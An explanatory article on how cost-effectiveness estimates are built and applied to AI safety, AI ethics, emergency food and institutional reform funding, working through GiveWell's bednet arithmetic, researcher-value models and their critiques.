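# Cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety and AI ethics work

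## What a cost-effectiveness estimate measures

A cost-effectiveness estimate is a calculation of how much good a given sum of money does, such as the number of lives a health programme saves per million dollars. Charities and governments use these estimates to choose between programmes. A small number of researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out where money and time do the most good), have applied the method to artificial intelligence. They want to estimate how much good an additional dollar would do in AI safety and in AI ethics.

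AI safety work aims to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Part of it is technical alignment research, which seeks to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and to keep control of systems that do not. The rest is governance work on policy, regulation and agreements between states. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one large philanthropic funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists grants including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control models that may be working against their operators. Longview, another philanthropic organisation, has funded discussions of AI and arms control between the United States and China.

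AI ethics work deals with fairness, accountability and transparency. It aims to reduce harm that AI and automated decisions already cause, such as when a hiring program turns away qualified applicants from one group or a benefits system cuts off people entitled to payments. Ten American foundations have formed a joint initiative called Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, describes as a $500 million commitment over five years. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the first recipients include the AI Now Institute, which does policy research on accountability, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with communities that AI affects. Each received $500,000. Humanity AI also supports journalism, education and the arts, so only some of its money goes to AI ethics in this sense.

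### The chain of terms

Every estimate multiplies the same few terms, whatever the cause:

good per dollar = size of the harm × share of it that the work can remove × part of that share that one more dollar removes × value of each unit saved

Bednets against malaria show the terms at their clearest. In August 2025 GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities do the most good per dollar, recommended $9.6 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to deliver nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell (2026) published the arithmetic:

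- **Size of the harm.** At $24 per child under five, counting both the net and its delivery, the money reaches 400,000 children. About 24% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves roughly 300,000. A net protects a child for about a year and a half, and malaria kills about 1.1% of unprotected children in Ituri each year. Multiplied together, these come to some 5,000 deaths.
- **Share removable.** Nets prevent about half of those deaths, or 2,500.
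- **Effect of a dollar.** Dividing $9.6 million by 2,500 gives about $3,800 per child's death averted. One more dollar averts about 0.00026 of a death.
- **Value.** GiveWell weighs the deaths of young children against the deaths of older people and the higher incomes that healthier children later earn. Young children's lives make up 63% of the total benefit. After this and several adjustments, for instance for the chance that another funder would have stepped in, the cost comes to $3,700 per life saved.

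The 50% would be the hardest term to guess, but researchers have measured it. Cochrane, a body that pools the results of medical trials, reviewed 23 trials of treated nets with more than 275,000 participants and concluded that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect. GiveWell then checked whether the effect holds in Congo. Provinces there distribute nets at different times, so its analysts compared households on either side of provincial borders where only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that the campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths.

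Even in a bednet estimate, the size of the harm is uncertain. Few deaths of Congolese children have a reliably recorded cause, so the malaria death rate comes from a model. GiveWell's middle range for that rate in Ituri is 0.44% to 1.8%. Using the low end cuts the grant's estimated value by more than half, and using the high end raises it by more than half. Varying the effect of nets across its range, 40% to 60%, changes the estimated value by only about a fifth in either direction.

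Another example is a grant for alignment research and an audit of a hiring tool. In the audit, an outside examiner might compare the tool's pass rates for different groups of applicants, or give it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

| Term | Bednets in Ituri | Alignment grant | Audit of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Modelled from surveys and health data | Guessed: nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe | Partly measurable: applicants screened, times the gap in pass rates |
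| Share removable | Measured in trials | Guessed | Measurable for one tool, by testing it again after a repair |
| Effect of one more dollar | Measured: cost per child reached | Salaries and computing costs known, their effect on the risk guessed | Price of an audit known, the employer's response guessed |
| Value of what is saved | A moral choice | A moral choice, which turns heavily on whether future generations count | Lost wages have a price; the insult of an unfair rejection has no agreed one |

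The two AI columns have different kinds of gap. An auditor with access to an employer's records can count the people the tool wrongly rejected. Their losses are less clear, since some of them soon found equally good jobs elsewhere. The employer may also read the audit and change nothing. A funder could find out by paying for audits at a randomly chosen half of a group of employers and comparing hiring at the two halves a year later. Even so, hardly anyone has filled in the chain for fairness work.

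No experiment has measured whether an alignment grant prevents an AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened and there is only one world in which it could. Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as whether a new technique makes a model deceive its users less often, but estimating how much those results change the probability of a catastrophe requires judgement.

### Units

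Health economists usually measure health losses in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, and a year of illness counts as a fraction of a DALY according to its severity. This lets economists compare a child's death with a decade of chronic pain.

Governments use the value of a statistical life to convert the deaths a regulation would prevent into a sum of money they can compare with its cost. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to eliminate a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure American agencies use. That figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and saving a life can cost far less.

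The GiveWell benchmark is the cost of saving a life through the charities GiveWell recommends. *Our Top Charities* (GiveWell, 2025) reports average costs per life saved from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets, for money GiveWell directed between 2022 and 2024. The value of a statistical life is roughly 2,000 times as high. A project that saves lives at $1 million each is therefore a bargain by a government's standard and a very poor buy by GiveWell's, so any claim that AI work is "cost-effective" depends on which standard the claimant uses.

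GiveWell uses "benchmark" differently, to mean the good done by giving cash to very poor people. It scores its grants as multiples of this benchmark, and it gave the Ituri grant a score of 16. GiveWell (2026) calls all these numbers "extremely rough" and advises readers not to take them literally.

For catastrophes, the common unit is a basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point) of existential risk, the probability that humanity dies out or suffers an equally permanent collapse. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many lives would cost $4 billion at $5,000 per life and $8 trillion at $10 million per life. Both sums leave out future generations, and people who count them get far larger ones.

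"In expectation" refers to expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A $10 million project with a 1% chance of preventing 100,000 deaths has an expected value of 1,000 deaths averted, or $10,000 per life. By this measure, it is equal to a programme that reliably saves 1,000 people for the same money, even though the project has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Donors who dislike those odds can reasonably reject that equivalence. GiveWell used the same method on a small scale in its bednet estimate, where it put the chance that someone else would have paid for the Ituri campaign at 5% and lowered its estimate of the grant's value by about 4%.

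### The next dollar

Donors control only the money they add, so they need to know the marginal effect, which is the effect of the next dollar. The average effect of all the dollars so far is usually higher, because sensible funders take the best opportunities first. For example, GiveWell reported that in 2025 it generally considered grants that scored at least 8 times its cash benchmark, while its grants averaged 16 times. It lowers the threshold when it expects more funding, and by May 2026 the threshold was 6 times.

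If a grant that scores 16 saves a life for $3,700, then one that scores 6, with the same mix of benefits, saves one for about $9,900. The usual figure of $3,500 to $5,500 per life is an average over past grants. Comparing the next dollar spent on AI safety with that average makes bednets look better than comparing it with the next dollar spent on bednets would.

The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the spending, can change an estimate just as much. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes its largest grant to date, $276 million for nets across Congo. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with 46 million. The main reason is that the Global Fund, an international funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets, and is now expected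 to spend that money on delivery. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Counting all 92 million nets would have made the grant look about twice as cost-effective.

The same correction is harder to make in AI because donors usually have to guess what would have happened without their money, whereas GiveWell could ask the Global Fund about its plans. A researcher whose salary a donor pays might otherwise have done similar work inside an AI company, or gone to build more powerful models. An employer might have dropped a biased hiring tool after the first lawsuit, even without an audit.

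### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists came to these calculations through global health. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007, and an early post on its blog, *What a “life saved” means*, put the cost of saving a life in Africa at around $1,000. *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* (2016) later explained that GiveWell was giving the calculations less weight because it had found some of them badly flawed, but GiveWell now calls them the most important single input into its recommendations.

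GiveWell helped to set up Open Philanthropy, which became a separate organisation in 2017 and is now Coefficient Giving. Much AI safety work is therefore funded from the same tradition that produced the cost-effectiveness estimates for bednets. That tradition had to find a way to handle causes with no trials. In *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities (2026) describes the usual approach. People first divide their resources between broad causes by rule of thumb, then make detailed estimates within each cause, in that cause's own units. By its count, only 2% of the movement's priority-setting effort in 2025 went into comparing options across causes.

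The rule of thumb has three factors: scale (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how few resources it has) and tractability (how much of it a given increase in resources removes). Some writers say "importance" for scale. The factors can be written so that they multiply out to good per dollar:

- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
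- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

A hypothetical problem causes a million DALYs, and the world spends $10 million on it. If doubling that spending would remove a tenth of the problem, the extra $10 million would avert 100,000 DALYs. At that rate, one more dollar would avert 0.01 DALY, which is $100 per DALY. If the world already spent $100 million and doubling it would still remove a tenth of the problem, the figure would be $1,000 per DALY.

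Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. If the whole field grew at that pace, a dollar would achieve about a third as much as it did a year earlier, unless the problem had become larger or easier to work on. Coefficient Giving is spending faster because it thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which is a claim about scale and timing. Humanity AI's $500 million comes to about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so AI ethics seems to have the better case on neglectedness alone. Neither budget represents its whole field, since companies, universities and governments also fund both kinds of work. We can conclude little from a tenfold difference in spending, because nobody knows whether doubling the money in either field would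 remove a tenth of the problem or a thousandth of it.

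## Estimates for one more AI safety researcher

For people choosing a career, the cost-effectiveness question is how much one more person working to prevent an AI catastrophe would reduce the risk of one. A few effective altruists have tried to estimate this, often to settle their own career plans. The people in the field are easier to count than the dollars spent on it. A count from September 2025 found about 1,100 people working on AI safety at 113 organisations, roughly 600 of them in technical work.

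### The Oxford calculator

In August 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a small research group in Oxford, put an interactive calculator on its website. It adapts a method from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. A visitor enters three guesses: the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work people will do; the number of safety researchers by the time such systems exist; and the share of the bad outcomes that doubling that number would avert. In the discussion under *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, a commenter wrote the formula out, which in words is:

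chance that one career averts the catastrophe = total risk × share averted by a doubling ÷ (2 × eventual number of researchers)

With invented inputs, for example, someone who puts the risk at 5%, expects 1,000 researchers and thinks a doubling would avert a tenth of the bad outcomes gets 2.5 in a million. The makers expected such answers to be right to within a few orders of magnitude. They also offered a benchmark based on the fact that fewer than 10 billion people are alive and together probably have a lot of influence over the future. A career with much less than a one-in-10-billion chance of averting catastrophe therefore looks like a poor use of one person's share of that influence. The example result is 25,000 times that benchmark, but the benchmark is low because a capable graduate has more than an average share of influence in almost any job.

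The same commenter complained that the formula treats the eventual size of the field as independent of one newcomer's effect on it. Both could vary by orders of magnitude, and the commenter thought they were closely correlated. Someone who joins a tiny field that later becomes large may have helped bring in many of the later arrivals.

Cotton-Barratt had explained why it makes sense to think in doublings. Suppose a problem might take $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion to solve, and each looks equally likely. Raising total spending from $10 million to $100 million would then add as much chance of success as raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion, at a hundredth of the cost. When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources they put in. The value of one more unit is then proportional to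 1/x, where x is the total resources people will have put in by the time they need the solution.

The paper applies this to a choice between safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years and safety work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. It uses guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as well aimed at the early case as at the late case, and that the late case would attract ten times as much work in total. The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late case.

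That result assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed the opposite extreme, that work attracts more work and a total that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger permanently. The value of new work then depends on how much people have already done. The median guess was that they had done three times as much for the late case, and the late case came out about 1.5 times as valuable as the early one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. The individual guesses varied so much that the first model gives anything from 0.12 (using the lowest answer to each question) to 153 (using the highest).

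According to *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on risks from powerful technologies, recommended $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt to build a fuller model of the cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety. The model was meant to cover different arrival dates and designs for human-level AI, and to include diminishing returns. The dates would come from existing forecasts. Historical cases in which people tried to predict how to head off a coming problem would show how near-sighted such efforts tend to be. Experts would supply the remaining inputs, including the effect of safety work on the risk.

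### Pricing a researcher

A donor also needs to know the cost of adding a researcher. The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer group that spent January to May 2017 deciding where to give £10,000, estimated this cost when it modelled the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that does mathematical research on alignment. Bensinger (2017) announced the result to MIRI's supporters in *June 2017 Newsletter*. The group estimated that a MIRI researcher's whole career costs $1.8 million, with a range of $1 million to $3 million (forum thread, *Quant model for AI safety donations*).

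The thread also shows how to convert the effect of one career into a cost per unit of risk reduction. If a career costs $1 million and lowers existential risk by one in a million, each dollar lowers it by one in a trillion. That is $100 million per basis point of risk reduction, or $125 per life saved in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. At the Oxford group's price, the figures would be $180 million per basis point and $225 per life.

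Other prices in the thread range from about $100,000 to about $1 million per worker per year. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours implicitly used the lower figure. The higher one comes from a 2018 survey in which effective altruist organisations valued a senior hire at $3 million over three years and a junior hire at $450,000. Salary is only part of the cost, and MIRI's 2019 budget allocated about half its spending to research staff. Even so, a tenfold uncertainty is modest for this subject.

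Another modeller compared the MIRI model with global poverty programmes and found that MIRI came out ahead even counting only people alive today. But Sittler and Jacob L, who ran the group, called their models "extremely speculative" in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*. Four of the nine members had dropped out by the end, so the two organisers themselves chose which four charities to model, partly on hunches about impact and partly because the modelling would be intellectually interesting. They settled the final inputs in one session of about six hours. The estimates for the best and worst of the four charities differed by two orders of magnitude, and the money went to 80,000 Hours.

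### Average and marginal researchers

Jordan Taylor built a spreadsheet in 2022 to see how much any opinion would have to change before a career in AI safety stopped looking worthwhile. It combines the chance that AI surpasses skilled people at most valuable work, the chance that such a system would be misaligned by default, and the chance that the research community would then avert disaster. Taylor's weakly held guess for the first was 20% within 20 years, and Taylor put the last at 10% in the cases where safety work plausibly matters. The spreadsheet then divides the result by the number of researchers to get each one's share.

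If I assume, for illustration, round numbers of a 10% chance of misalignment and a field of 1,000 people, the chain gives 20% × 10% × 10% ÷ 1,000, or 2 in a million. That is 16,000 living people in expectation, not counting future generations. Taylor concluded that the career looks poor only to someone who confidently believes all three of the following: that the field will have plenty of staff, that its work will almost certainly be useless, and that humanity will very probably die out soon anyway.

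A reader objected that dividing a field's total effect by its headcount gives the average effect of its members, and a newcomer adds less than the average. If 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of averting disaster, 500 of them would probably have had much more than a 5% chance, so the second 500 added less than the first.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a later set of models, shows how far the average effect of people in the field can exceed the effect of adding one more. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. One model uses the assumption that 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each. Another uses the assumption that the risk falls by 20 points along a logarithmic curve as the field grows to an ideal size of 100,000. On that curve, one more person in a field of 350 averts 49 microdooms.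 The first 350 people lower the risk by about 10 points, nearly the same as in the first model, so the average effect is about six times the marginal effect. The gap widens as a field grows. On the same curve, one more person in a field of 1,100 averts about 16 microdooms.

Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet that assumes each extra researcher contributes a fixed percentage less than the one before. The user sets the rate of decline by estimating how much of the benefit half the field would achieve. If the estimate is 70%, the next researcher is worth about 38% of the average one, and the 2 in a million above becomes about 0.8 in a million.

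Another commenter disagreed with assuming diminishing returns, arguing that a brilliant researcher might have no chance of success alone but a good chance at the centre of a large organisation, in which case the hundredth colleague adds more than the tenth. Research fields do sometimes work like that, but nobody has the data to say whether AI safety does.

An individual may also fall short of the average because a few researchers may produce most of the impact. In one of the microdoom models, a tenth of the people produce 90% of the impact. The typical researcher in that model averts 31 microdooms, while the mean is 286, which is more than a researcher at the 90th percentile averts. Taylor replied that someone who has not yet started cannot tell how much impact they will have and should use the mean. That seems right for someone who knows nothing about their own abilities, but a commenter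 pointed out that a publication record or a place on a top doctoral programme is evidence of where they will fall.

### The doubling rule

The reader who raised the objection also proposed a replacement, which was to suppose that each doubling of cumulative effort removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. Call that fraction r, the current risk R and the cumulative spending so far S. If spending started at S₀, when the risk was R₀, the number of doublings since then is log₂(S/S₀), and the risk now is

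R = R₀ × (1 − r)^log₂(S/S₀)

The same expression can be written as a power of spending, R = R₀ × (S/S₀)^(−k), with k = −ln(1 − r)/ln 2. Differentiating with respect to S gives the marginal effect:

reduction in risk per extra dollar = R × (−ln(1 − r)/ln 2) ÷ S

If r = 5%, k is 0.074, so a 1% increase in total spending removes 0.074% of the remaining risk. The formula also works with S measured in researcher-years.

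In an illustrative case, the risk is 1%, $2 billion has been spent so far, and each doubling of total spending cuts the risk by 5%. One more dollar then lowers the risk by 0.01 × 0.074 ÷ 2,000,000,000, or 3.7 in 10 trillion. At that rate, lowering the risk by one basis point costs $270 million and saves 800,000 living people in expectation, or about $340 per person. The cost per basis point rises with spending, reaching about $570 million when the total is $4 billion.

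| Risk | Cut per doubling | Total spending | Cost per basis point | Cost per living person saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | $2 billion | $270 million | $340 |
| 1% | 0.5% | $2 billion | $2.8 billion | $3,500 |
| 1% | 5% | $20 billion | $2.7 billion | $3,400 |
| 10% | 5% | $2 billion | $27 million | $34 |

A cut of 0.5% per doubling, instead of 5%, makes the work ten times as expensive and brings its cost to the edge of the GiveWell benchmark of $3,500 to $5,500. No experiment or historical record favours 5% over 0.5%.

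The third row sets S to everything people will have spent by the time powerful AI arrives. This is the right total in Cotton-Barratt's first model, where present work does not bring in future work. If the total grows from $2 billion to $20 billion by then, a dollar spent today buys a tenth as much as it would with S at $2 billion. In the second model, where work attracts more work, S should be the total spent so far, so the first row's estimate applies. Both totals are rising fast, given how quickly Coefficient Giving is raising its spending.

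### A student's calculator

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, deciding between AI safety and founding a company in order to give the profits away, used the doubling rule to compare a safety career with donations to GiveWell's charities. The student wanted a floor that sceptics would accept, and built the calculator with a good deal of help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Its main defaults were:

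| Input | Default | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records |
| Risk removed per doubling of research | 5% | A forum comment that suggested 5–10% |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgement |
| The newcomer's output | 1.7 of the field's 15,000 researcher-years | 3.6 years of work before AI ends the career, marked down for inexperience |
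| People at stake | 90 billion | Those alive now plus future births, allowing for other causes of extinction and a 50% chance that the catastrophe is permanent |
| Cost of saving a life by donation | $4,000 | GiveWell |

The 5% comes from the forum comment that replied to Taylor, which said the results would be similar to Taylor's but a bit smaller if a doubling were worth 5–10%. The next calculation used that supposition as its default.

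The student estimated that the career equals $13.6 million in donations before any discount. Donations are discounted because a child saved by a bednet today might have been saved anyway by an AI that soon ends poverty, or might die in the catastrophe. On the student's timeline, a donation keeps 74% of its face value, so matching the career takes $18.4 million, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

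Multiplying the published inputs through the doubling rule gives about 1,700 lives, or $6.8 million at $4,000 each, which is half the stated total. Leaving out the 50% chance of permanence would close nearly all of the gap and may explain it.

The student also reported results for other inputs. With a risk of 0.38%, the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 according to 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) in a forecasting tournament, the answer falls to "roughly $2.5M per year". This matches the formula, in which the result is proportional to the risk. The student's other figure, $1 million a year for a cut of 3% per doubling instead of 5%, does not match the formula, which gives $3 million, or $1.5 million with the lower risk as well. Changing this input alone would lower the answer from $5.1 million to $1 million only if the cut were about 1% per doubling.

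The student treated the choice to count 90 billion people as settled, but it affects the estimate more than either of these. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive reduces the estimate to about $450,000 a year. Like most of the others, the student also left out the chance that safety work makes things worse, which Rethink Priorities includes in its models.

A member of Samotsvety then pointed out that the group's published estimate of the risk, from 2022, was 25%, and that the January 2026 forecast of AI timelines the student had cited did not exist. The real one dated from 2023. In May 2026 the student added a notice saying that other numbers were probably wrong too, that the piece now only demonstrated what sceptical assumptions imply, and that anyone using the calculator should enter their own figures. The Samotsvety member thought that the remaining inputs looked reasonable and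 that the original ones still made a conservative estimate. Replacing 0.75% with 25% and leaving the other inputs unchanged raises the result from $5.1 million a year to about $170 million.

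## Cost per unit of extinction risk: safety research, emergency food and government reform

A donor comparing AI safety with work on nuclear war or government decision-making needs a common measure, and the usual one is dollars per basis point of existential risk reduced.

### AI safety against emergency food

Two papers use this kind of price to compare AI safety with preparations for other global disasters. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) covers events that could shut down power grids and factories worldwide, such as an extreme solar storm. The preparations costed include shortwave radios with their own power supply and tested instructions for farming with hand tools. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) covers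 nuclear winter and other shocks to harvests. In this case the money would pay for planning and research on resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

Both papers use nearly the same model of AI safety, which the authors adapted from the Oxford Prioritisation Project's model and from work by Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. They ran it as a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times (here 32,000) with inputs drawn at random from assumed ranges. These are the inputs for 2022:

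| Input | Average | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.3% to 38% |
| Share of that risk due to AI | 26% | 6.4% to 58% |
| AI risk, guessed directly | 8% | 0.8% to 20% |
| Safety researchers by the time dangerous AI exists | 500 | 90 to 1,000 |
| Further share of bad outcomes averted by doubling the work | 3% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Researchers eventually added by one newcomer, counting the newcomer | 2.3 | 0.75 to 5 |
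| Cost of a researcher's career | $6 million | $3 million to $10 million |

Multiplying the first two rows gives an AI risk of about 4.2%. The authors gave this method two-thirds of the weight and the direct guess one-third, because splitting the question in two forces more thought. The combined risk is about 5.4%.

Doubling the field from 500 researchers to 1,000 averts 3% of the 5.4% risk, and the average newcomer contributes one five-hundredth of that gain. The authors assumed logarithmic returns, so the first newcomer contributes 1.4 times the average. The risk averted is 5.4% × 3% ÷ 500 × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ $6 million, or 1.7 in a trillion per dollar. At that rate, a one-basis-point reduction costs a little under $60 million. The model omits the salaries of the 1.3 extra researchers each newcomer attracts, which the authors acknowledge makes AI safety look more cost-effective. Including them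 would raise the cost to about $130 million.

The simulation gives a much less precise answer than this. Its results are shares of humanity's future potential, and since an existential catastrophe would destroy roughly all of that potential, a gain of one ten-thousandth amounts to one basis point of risk reduction. The 90% range converts to between $10 million and $5 billion per basis point. The 2021 version gave $20 million to $12.5 billion, with a midpoint about twice as high. Much of the spread comes from the doubling input, whose high end is a hundred times its low end. The estimate of the size of the risk has sources and matches one by the philosopher Toby Ord, but the 3% is a judgement.

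Denkenberger later gave the median as $2.5 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk, which is $250 million per basis point, or about $310 per living person saved in expectation. This estimate applies to the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety, consistent with the other inputs, in which 500 careers at $6 million each cost $3 billion. The median cost is higher than the $60 million above because a few runs with very favourable draws raise the average effect of a dollar without changing the typical run.

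There are two estimates for the emergency food programme, one using Sandberg's inputs and one using Denkenberger's, which drew on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Sandberg's averages are a 0.5% chance per year of full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, a loss of 7% of humanity's future potential if it happens, and a 20% cut in that loss from the food programme. The programme costs $40 million and stays useful for about 75 years. Together, these figures give a cost of roughly $760,000 per basis point of risk reduction.

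At these costs, the probability that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety is 84% with the survey inputs and 93% with Sandberg's. For the next dollar spent on resilient foods, the probabilities are 98% and 99%. They are higher because less than $1 million had been spent on resilient foods when the estimates were made.

The two versions gave different results for the loss of industry. With Denkenberger's inputs, which drew on a poll at an effective altruism conference, the last dollar of the programme had an 88% chance of being more cost-effective than AI safety, and was 20 times as cost-effective on average. With Sandberg's inputs it had an even chance, but was only a twentieth as cost-effective on average. This is possible because the AI estimate has a small chance of being extremely high, which raises its average but has little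 effect on how often it is the higher of the two. Denkenberger and colleagues considered the probabilities more robust than the ratios of averages. A donor who wants the highest expected value would still go by the averages, and so with Sandberg's inputs would choose AI safety over the last dollar of the industry programme.

### Who gains from the comparison

Denkenberger works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that researches both kinds of preparation. ALLFED's summary of the food paper concludes that resilient foods should be "a top priority". ALLFED also ran the survey, and eight of the 32 researchers it contacted replied. Four of the eight had ties to ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. On average, the respondents expected a sudden 10% fall in world food production to reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13%, while Sandberg put the reduction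 at 0.03%. The authors acknowledge that the replies probably favour food.

They also tested how easily the result would reverse. AI safety became more cost-effective than the next dollar spent on food only when they set three food inputs to their pessimistic ends in one version and five in the other. They did not vary the AI inputs.

Outside reviewers also had reservations. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* (David Reinstein, 2023) includes extracts from three reviews commissioned by the Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, thought it was too early to move money from AI safety based on this paper alone. Bates wanted evidence that spending $86 million on resilient foods would achieve more than spending nothing, since companies might develop the foods anyway. Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement, noted that the authors had not tested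 whether a model with a different structure would give the same result.

ALLFED's interest does not seem to have distorted the AI half of the comparison. For the 2021 paper, the authors changed the Oxford model in ways that roughly doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of AI safety, which worked against their own cause.

Impact List, a website that ranks 73 wealthy donors by the expected good of their donations, provides a second cost estimate for AI safety. In a July 2026 comment on *Introducing Impact List*, Denkenberger noted that the site's figure is $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, and called this "pretty good agreement" with the papers' $2.5 million. These figures are equivalent to $120 million and $250 million per basis point.

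The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The site's creator gets most of the estimates from language models, which rely heavily on existing effective altruist research, so the two figures may draw on the same sources. *Introducing Impact List* also says that the site does not separate average from marginal effects, whereas the papers' figure is explicitly marginal.

Both parties had a stake in the ranking. Denkenberger argued that the site should stop rating ALLFED as ordinary disaster relief and give it a figure close to AI safety's. The site's creator hopes the ranking will change where rich people give, and expects it to send more money to AI safety if that cause stays at the top.

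Denkenberger accepted that outside estimates put the cost-effectiveness of ALLFED's work closer to that of AI safety. The one cited in the thread is by Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, who spent 15 to 20 hours estimating the cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical programme to show that food production could scale up quickly in a nuclear winter. Her very rough figure was $260 million per basis point, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. That is more than 300 times the $760,000 implied by Sandberg's averages, and almost identical to the median for AI safety. The projects differ somewhat, but a gap that large removes most of emergency food's advantage over AI safety.

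Denkenberger also now expects total spending on AI safety to be far higher than the assumed $3 billion. Under logarithmic returns, the cost per basis point rises in proportion to that total, so the median would be $2.5 billion if spending reached $30 billion and the other inputs stayed the same. Denkenberger thinks the comparison with emergency food has not changed much, because the war in Ukraine and advances in AI have raised the yearly risk of nuclear war and of engineered pandemics.

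### Reforming powerful institutions

Governance work can also aim to improve the institutions that will make decisions in a crisis. One study estimated how much donors could reduce existential risk by improving the most important ones, including the Executive Office of the President of the United States. Its summary suggested that spending $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total, could lower the risk by about one percentage point. That is about $10 million per basis point.

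A reader who opened the spreadsheet behind the summary estimated that the work was a hundred times less cost-effective. A note there described the effort as lasting a century, so the reader took $100 million to be the yearly cost per institution. Ten institutions would then cost $100 billion over the century, and $1 billion would buy about one basis point of risk reduction.

The study's author replied that the first reading was correct. Each estimate assumed a single $100 million grant to improve one institution, perhaps paid out over several years, with the benefits arriving over the century. The yearly budget in the summary covered several institutions, so ten would cost $1 billion in total. The whole gap came from counting one payment as a hundred annual payments.

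The Executive Office example shows what a donor would have to believe to accept the intended reading. The model assumes the money would halve the existential risk this office contributes and that 40% of the improvement would have happened anyway, for a net reduction of 0.135 percentage points. If that costs $10 billion, a basis point costs about $740 million. If it costs $100 million, a basis point costs $7.4 million, and a single large philanthropic grant would remove a sizeable part of the existential risk from the White House.

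The reader called the intended figure "quite optimistic". The author had built the model mainly to rank institutions against each other, and warned against relying on the absolute numbers. But comparing institutional reform with other causes requires an absolute number. At $10 million per basis point, reform is 25 times cheaper than AI safety at Denkenberger's median estimate, and at $1 billion it is four times as expensive.

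### Setting a threshold

A funder with such estimates still has to decide what price is low enough. Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviewed ten ways to settle this, in a piece written some years earlier for SoGive, a charity that advises donors. Sempere recommended two without reservation:

| Method | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | No | Nobody can run several copies of the world |
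| Shapley values, which divide credit among everyone who contributed | No | They would need even more copies |
| Natural experiments, such as comparing people just above and just below a fellowship's cut-off | No | Suitable cases are unlikely to turn up, and most projects are too small |
| Estimating the reduction in risk directly | Maybe | It makes projects comparable, but the estimator may not trust the answer |
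| Asking people how much they value projects relative to each other | Maybe | It records intuitions, slowly and opaquely |
| Counting intermediate outputs, such as research papers or meetings with officials | Yes | They are easier to estimate, though weighing one kind against another still takes judgement |
| Sanity checks and cut-off prices | Yes | They settle the clear cases |
| Copying another funder's threshold | Not really | Other funders have their own beliefs and constraints, and may be copying too |
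| Expert intuition | In moderation | It depends on the expert, but nothing can yet replace it |
| Scoring projects on a checklist | No | Twice the score does not mean twice the value |

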